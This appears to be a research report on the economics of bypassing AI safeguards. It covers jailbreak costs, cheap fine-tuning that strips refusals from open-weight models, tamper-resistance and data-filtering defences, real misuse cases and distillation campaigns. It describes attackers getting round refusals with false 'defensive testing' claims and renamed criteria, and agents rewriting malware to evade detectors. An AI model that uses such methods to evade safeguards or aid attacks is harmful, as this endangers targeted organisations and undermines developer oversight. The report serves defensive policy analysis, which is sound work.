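If a jailbreak costs *F* to find and *n* people use it, the average cost per person is *F*/*n* plus the cost of copying it. The universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find cost about $10,000 in labour at the professional rate, or about $10 per person if 1,000 people use it. The finder bears that whole cost, so the people who copy the jailbreak pay only for copying it.

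The average attacker's budget can therefore be a misleading guide to what a safeguard has to withstand. Participants in the public challenge spent an average of about 11 hours, and only four entrants passed every question. A developer who looked only at the typical participant would have concluded that the system was secure. But if the winning team had posted its method, everyone else could have used it the same day.

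In such a case, the relevant budget is the largest one among the people who publish. States and criminal groups may have more money than hobbyists, but they have little reason to publish a working jailbreak, which would alert the developer. Researchers publish as part of their job, and some have substantial resources. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, put months of expert work into Boundary Point Jailbreaking before releasing a paper about it. Even if a paper leaves out the working prompts, readers learn which approach succeeded and can avoid trying many that fail.

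Copied jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions through two jailbreaks that disguise the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%. A hobbyist might not notice the difference in a screenshot, but it could ruin a long technical project. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could look for others that do less damage, and people who share their methods can compare them.

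A developer can limit the copying of a jailbreak by repairing a hosted model quickly or by paying the finder to keep quiet. If OpenAI's $50,000 payment keeps a jailbreak from 10,000 potential users, it costs $5 per person. But a confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it, and anyone else who finds the same weakness can still post it.

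## How much compute does it take to remove safeguards from open-weight models?

*Badllama 3* (2024) reported that anyone could remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B, a leading open-weight model at the time, for less than $2.50 of rented compute. The developer can't patch the model or pay the finder to keep quiet, because the attacker is working on a private copy. Teaching a model dangerous knowledge that it lacks is much more expensive. The main study of that task assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on compute.

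### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of text. Later training uses far less data and teaches the model to answer helpfully and to decline some requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that later training brings them out in a usable form.

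Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous question but leaves most of what it knows about the subject in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls this kind of change a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. An attacker who wants help with chemistry doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry, because a little more training can change the response and make the knowledge available again.

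Safeguards are so shallow that people can partly remove them by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened a model's safeguards, though less than training on harmful ones.

### How the price fell

Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples and a few dollars to remove the safety behaviour from a commercial hosted model through its provider's fine-tuning service. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports these figures in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026).

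In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that fine-tuning could also remove safeguards from open-weight models, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities on two others.

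Nine months later, *Badllama 3* reported removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one processor for under $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version for under 50 cents. The upper limit on the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model had fallen 80-fold, mostly because of better methods. According to the paper, the job took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The changes to the model also fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copy without repeating the work.

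### Models with a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models are now more than ten times the size of Llama 3 70B. Hadley reports that people have stripped the safeguards from large models within days of release, and that researchers have removed them from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. He adds that removal is less certain at this scale and can make the model perform worse.

A rough calculation suggests that the compute is still cheap. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Even ten million tokens of further training, far more than ten examples contain, would take about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or 80 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. Memory adds to the cost, because the weights take up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and so need four servers of eight H100s each. At October's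 list price, those servers cost about $128 an hour, so a ten-hour job would cost roughly $1,300. This excludes failed attempts and the wages of someone who can manage 32 chips at once.

In a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, two models that outsiders had stripped of safety training and posted online complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Across all 27 models tested, including these two, 57% of responses were full refusals. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses and allowed one attempt per request, with no jailbreaks. The answers weren't necessarily correct when a model complied, and stripping a model of safety training may make its answers worse.

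For hacking, an attacker may have few refusals to remove. Shortly before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version with its safeguards in place. According to CTC Sentinel, the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

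### Adding knowledge the model lacks

An attacker who removes a model's refusals can use all the knowledge already in the model. To add to that knowledge, the attacker has to find and check new training material and pay for much longer training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of how far such training could extend the capabilities of gpt-oss, run before OpenAI released the open-weight model. The study also tested removing the model's safeguards, although Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer published such a test.

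Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure compute budget. The low end of that range, $1 million, is the entire budget of an operation in RAND's OC3 tier and would rent an H100 for about 250,000 hours. The attacker could not afford to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of further training on gpt-oss itself.

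The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's training methods on the 120-billion-parameter version. They first trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its scores on general tests. Then they trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and practice at searching the web, and another in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

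The comparison models were three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against other open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down | about equal to Kimi K2 | one point better |
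| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | worse |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | no clear difference | worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | clearly better | worse |
| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | about equal |
| Professional hacking challenges | not compared | worse |

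The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay hidden on a live network.

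Biology scores improved substantially, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search. A large budget therefore seems to have added only modestly to what an attacker with far fewer resources could achieve. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss gave attackers few new options.

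The study probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because the specialist datasets were small and the researchers did not try further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not give the rival models the same training, which might have raised those models' scores and made gpt-oss look less distinctive. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome, though SecureBio's tests give some outside support.

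Wallace and colleagues also note a weakness in judging each release against the models already available. If every new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass this comparison while the small increases add up to a dangerous level. They therefore recommend also assessing a model's absolute abilities.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can try to make the weights harder to alter. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by simulating attacks during training. In each round, they trained a copy of the model on forbidden material, as an attacker would, and measured how much of the blocked capability it had recovered. They then adjusted the original weights so that the next simulated attack would recover less.

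The choice of measurement strongly affected how long the model resisted an attack. With one version, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. (A step is one update of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples.) With a different measurement, the model resisted throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps.

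They assumed the attacker would use far less compute than pretraining requires, since anyone with enough compute to pretrain a model could train one without safeguards. This is reasonable, but it leaves a huge range of compute budgets between a few hundred training steps and a full pretraining run.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) later examined several claims that such defences are durable and warned against relying on these defences in their current state. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this work and another evaluation found that Tamirisa's method held up poorly against further training and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

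Researchers have since found weaknesses in other defences. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without retraining them. The defences were designed on the assumption that an attacker would need to teach the model harmful knowledge, but the models still contained much of it. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models and found that current defences added after pretraining were largely unsuccessful.

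A claim that a safeguard survived a certain number of steps applies only to the attacks that the safeguard's designers tried. A different attack may remove it in fewer steps, or none.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using public questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. The filter that used the least compute discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. A more selective version passed those documents to a classifier, which chose the ones to discard. Even the most compute-intensive filter added less than 1% to the compute used in training.

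When the models had to judge possible answers one at a time, the unfiltered model chose correctly on 36% of the questions and the most strictly filtered one on 24%, about the same as guessing. Their average scores on general knowledge differed by about half a percentage point. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, whereas defences added after pretraining had failed at least ten times sooner.

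Compared with the cost of pretraining, however, the attack was tiny:

- **Tokens.** Pretraining used 550 billion tokens, so the attack used 0.055% as many, or about one for every 1,800.
- **Processor time.** The attack took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. Training the model took about 15,600, so the attack used about 0.2% as much.
- **Money.** At the H100's October list price, the attack would cost about $140 and the training about $62,000.

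These figures give the size of the attack that the models withstood, so breaking the models would take more compute, though how much more is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more.

They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Their attack used an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers. The collection and its test questions, which also cover chemistry and hacking, cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on similar material and would need expert help to choose it. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. If so, filtering would be most effective against a lone actor who can afford $140 of compute but doesn't know which papers matter.

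There is no good reason to expect these percentages to stay the same for much larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models of different sizes without medical text, which served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The larger the model, the smaller the share of its pretraining compute an attacker needed to restore the missing knowledge. If the percentages did stay the same, the attacker's costs would rise in proportion to the cost of pretraining. For a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, 0.055% would be $55,000 and 0.2% would be $200,000, both within the budget of an organised criminal group in RAND's OC3 tier.

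Their other results favour filtering. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which let them keep more of the useful text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an ordinary model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. Restoring the knowledge after filtering took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it after "unlearning", a method that tries to erase knowledge once pretraining is over. The models were far smaller than any leading system, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain at a trillion parameters.

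A partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on the same kind of question when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer. Adding a second defence after pretraining helped, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. This weakness matters more if the model can combine many sources that a novice could not than if the attacker could have found and understood the passage without the model.

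The method suits subjects where the dangerous knowledge is specific and appears in a small share of documents. It seems less suited to hacking, because a model that can find and fix faults in software has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

### Running the altered model

After removing the safeguards, the attacker still has to pay to run the model. Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. It would fit on three servers with eight H100s each. Renting all three would cost about $96 an hour at October's list price, or about $69,000 a month. A criminal group that uses the model constantly might find this worthwhile, but a hobbyist would have to use it for only a few hours or choose a smaller model.

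Sharing a server lowers the cost for each user. Hadley worries that someone will host a model with its safeguards removed in a country with permissive laws and sell access to anyone with an account. He calls a model's size a "logistics barrier" because the barrier disappears for everyone else once one person with enough hardware offers the service.

Commercial prices indicate how low running costs could be. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens costs $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' prices. The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker running a private copy might pay more, because large providers keep their chips busy by serving many customers at once.

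Running a model for an ambitious project can cost far more than removing its refusals. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 per exploit.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. An attacker who can't afford three servers may only need to wait for a smaller model with similar capabilities.

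### How far open-weight models trail

The delay between the best hosted models and comparable open-weight ones is now a matter of months, though it varies with the ability tested.

| Published | Ability | Open-weight models trail by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
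| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The May estimate is an average for models released since January 2026. Epoch AI says the difference in ability is similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it is based on different tests and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

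The gap could widen if hosted models improve in sudden jumps. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI cautioned that it can't use its estimate to predict when open-weight models will match them. In July, the hosted Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, according to Hadley's account of the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI.

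This delay limits how long a safeguard on a hosted model can keep a particular ability out of attackers' hands. Before a comparable open-weight model exists, the attacker has to get past the hosted model's safeguards. Afterwards, the attacker can choose the cheaper of two routes:

cost to the attacker = min(cost of a jailbreak, cost of removing refusals + cost of running the model)

Suppose jailbreaking a hosted model costs $58,000 in skilled labour, the lower bound calculated earlier for one of Anthropic's safeguards. Then someone releases a trillion-parameter open-weight model that is just as useful for the attacker's purpose. Removing its refusals costs about $1,300 by the estimate above, and running it for five days on an eight-chip server costs another $3,800, so the attacker would now pay about $5,100. That total would not change if the hosted model's developer made jailbreaking ten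 times as expensive.

The hosted model's safeguards still restrict access to abilities that the older open-weight model lacks. They also stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model and don't know where to find one with its safeguards removed. As long as hosted models keep improving, they will always have some abilities that open-weight models lack, but each new ability stays exclusive for only a few months. AISI describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

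None of these estimates measures the delay for biological weapons. That delay could be longer than the delay in general ability if the developers of open-weight models filtered their pretraining data well. But every developer of a comparable model would have to do so, because an attacker needs only one model whose data wasn't filtered well.

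## How have criminals and states used and attacked deployed models?

In most of the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, the attackers needed very little compute of their own. They sent requests to hosted models, which ran on the provider's chips, sometimes at someone else's expense. The main exception is distillation, in which a company collects huge numbers of a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, attributes more than 151 million such exchanges to Alibaba in three months. Nearly all the evidence comes from developers, who can report only the misuse they notice.

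### Two espionage campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group used the hosted model and got round its safeguards by claiming to be doing defensive security testing. A safeguard can't easily reject such a claim, because real security firms send similar requests when a client hires them to test its network. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, so it mainly replaced skilled labour. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's threat intelligence team found and stopped the campaign.

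In a later case, Anthropic disrupted an operation it links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. They used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Claude's safeguards did not stop them from automating their malware development. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the malware and rewrote it until the products no longer could. Attackers normally need time and skilled work to evade a new detection, but in this operation the agents did most of that work and people mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic's identification of the group agrees with earlier public reporting, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026.

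### Small groups with a long reach

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found suspected affiliates using Claude to search for exposed login details, break into systems and copy customer records. Their own equipment was modest, and one affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys. The affiliates also stole AI keys from several victims, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations under its owner's name. The model mostly made the attacks faster. One affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic detected the affiliates' accounts and banned them.

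In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist did comparable damage by attacking European political parties, news organisations and think tanks for a month. The activist used only stolen keys and switched between them so that the requests mixed with the owners' traffic. Claude's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took donor lists, membership records and a 15,000-message mailbox. Claude also helped the activist build a search engine that let visitors search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says that a campaign of this size would previously have required a team.

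Another group is hard to classify as either state or amateur. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but all of its hands-on break-ins were in China. Its automated search for flaws in network equipment found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the manufacturer) in one month. Zhang's attributes describe this group better than either label, because its members had skill and organisation but no obvious access to a large budget.

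None of these hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days along the way, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

### Propaganda and resold access

Anthropic also removed an account that a Russian-speaking operator used to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded the station. The operator supplied pro-Russian talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and staff contracts that required political loyalty. The safeguards only partly worked. When Claude objected to the political criteria in a system for scoring employees, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. When it refused to name real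 people as militants, the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources. The model did work that would otherwise have needed an office of staff. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the group.

Automated propaganda can be very cheap. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used one Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The prompts would have cost about $700 if each article took one 8,000-token prompt at 8 cents, 50 times Together AI's price for Qwen3-235B. Most of the articles drew little response from real readers.

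Other operators put their effort into looking credible. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's ban of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The campaign also published a fake index of national "sovereignty", according to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026).

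Criminals who want a model without safeguards can try to buy access, but they may not get what they pay for. A summary of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Xanthorox, an underground service that offers "jailbroken" models but relies on models hosted by commercial providers. If a provider closes the accounts behind such a service, its customers lose access. Anthropic found another group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. The number of such services is therefore a poor measure of how many altered models criminals have.

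### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals using fake accounts to distill its models in violation of its terms.

Anthropic first made these accusations in February, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). It made the accusation in a letter to senators and White House officials, according to The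 Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September, Anthropic published much larger counts. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
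| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added together. Either the campaign grew after early June or Anthropic later attributed more of the traffic to Alibaba.

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one request per account every 100 seconds. Moonshot AI sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, fewer than six a day from each. An ordinary customer might send as many, so a provider can't find such accounts by volume alone. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network and tries to trace that network to an organisation. But when it banned one pool of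 nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

The companies particularly wanted the reasoning Claude does before it answers, because it is valuable training material. Claude normally shows users only a summary of it. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks was similar but tried only 1,500 combinations per model.

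Distillation takes many answers because a model learns very little from each one. At the 8 cents per prompt assumed above, 151 million prompts would cost about $12 million, before any charge for the answers. This is more than the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation in RAND's scheme, although stolen keys and payment cards may have shifted some of the cost to other people. Training on the answers could be much cheaper than collecting them. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, one training pass over all of them with a model like Qwen3-235B would take about 14,000 H100-hours, or $56,000 at October's list price. The company would also need a capable model to start from and engineers to prepare the data.

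A large developer might still have trouble noticing a campaign of this size. At 9,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges contain about as many tokens as Google reports processing in 19 minutes.

Through distillation, a student model can also learn its teacher's abilities without learning its refusals. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, models improved significantly with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable. They gave up because of the safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less well protected. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could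 turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, but nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation.

### The companies' replies and the evidence

Three of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. After the September report, Moonshot AI declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside working hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

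China's government has answered at more length, first in July, after American officials accused Moonshot AI of copying US models to build Kimi K3. In the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also cited how soon Chinese models appear after American ones as evidence against the accusations, but fast copying would also produce a short delay. Babu quotes Anthropic's claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In September, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations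 on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry did not mention the fake accounts in either statement.

Some independent researchers also objected that the July claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic has since published dates, account numbers and descriptions of methods, but outsiders can't inspect its logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude.

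Three US government agencies supported the broader accusation in a joint warning. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They said the companies had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, so their warning may not be independent confirmation.

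### How much compute the attackers needed

Of the six main cases, only Alibaba's distillation clearly needed a large amount of compute. The two espionage campaigns, the ShinyHunters thefts, the activist's attacks and the radio propaganda all used ordinary access to a hosted model.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus, which gives a rough idea of what real attacks might cost. At one run per target, attacking the activist's 42 targets would cost about $3,600, well within RAND's $10,000 budget for a lone professional. Attacking the 30 targets in the Chinese espionage campaign would cost about $2,600. Real attacks may take far more tokens than simulated ones, but even a hundred runs per target would cost the activist about $360,000, which is within the budget of an organised criminal group.

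In all of these cases, the attackers used the model to get more work done with fewer people. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes attackers using models to research targets, deceive people and develop malware more productively in the last quarter of 2025. Attackers who want this kind of help need steady access to a capable model more than they need many chips.

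### Which models states used

States have used foreign hosted models, domestic hosted models and open-weight ones. Both espionage groups above used Claude. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reports that APT28, a Russian hacking group, used malware that queried a language model during live operations. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* lists Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder among the models that Russian and North Korean malware has used.

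Anthropic obtained evidence about the use of domestic models when it found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. The senders included a person probably affiliated with China's military, who was analysing surveillance video of one individual; engineers building a case management system for Chinese police; and someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. All of them thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic would not have seen these requests if Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had answered them themselves.

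None of these cases involved a model that an intelligence service had trained for itself. Such a model would leave no trace in a commercial developer's logs, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that states don't have such models.

### Who is missing from the reports

Developers detect some attackers more easily than others. If a developer caught half of the criminal operations on its platform but only a tenth of the state ones, a report with ten criminal cases and two state cases would reflect 20 operations of each kind. Nobody knows the real detection rates. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that developers detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success" and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

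Careless users are probably over-represented in the known cases. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned about a "large-scale, resource-intensive" Chinese campaign against dissidents partly because someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. ChatGPT refused to help the same person plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. A more cautious organisation would not have shared such documents with an American company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so one developer may see only part of it.

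Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so routine crime is missing too. The Anthropic study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a broader sample. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking over a year, and 67.3% of them used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This sample avoids the bias towards striking cases but still includes only the people Anthropic caught.

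These gaps weaken one of Anthropic's main conclusions, that AI has "leveled the playing field" between states and smaller groups. The activist's results show that one person can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations. But Anthropic is comparing only groups that used the same models and got caught. The most capable state teams might avoid hosted models, or use them only for tasks that look harmless, and the comparison would then leave out their best work.

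Someone distilling a model has to send requests to its provider, so a very large campaign is likely to leave evidence. But an attacker who uses a lot of compute on private chips to prepare a jailbreak may send the provider only a few requests at the end. The lack of documented cases of such attacks could mean that nobody needs to attack this way, or that developers can't see it.

Investigations at hacked organisations can reveal some of what developers miss, including operations that ran on open-weight models. But investigators may not be able to tell which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines evidence from Gemini with such investigations and other research. The same month, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to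 develop. The discovery may have prevented a large attack.

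## What can a developer buy with its larger compute budget?

Anthropic can screen every exchange with one of its large models using about 1% more compute than answering alone. In early 2025, similar screening took 23.7% more. A developer can also use its compute to attack its own safeguards millions of times before releasing a model. Bans, identity checks and restricted access need far less compute, but they can make accounts, identities or time scarce even for an attacker with plenty of money.

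### How classifiers screen traffic

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers have a model without safeguards write artificial requests and answers that cover the list. They create more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the full set along with harmless conversations. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and retrain without waiting for real cases of misuse.

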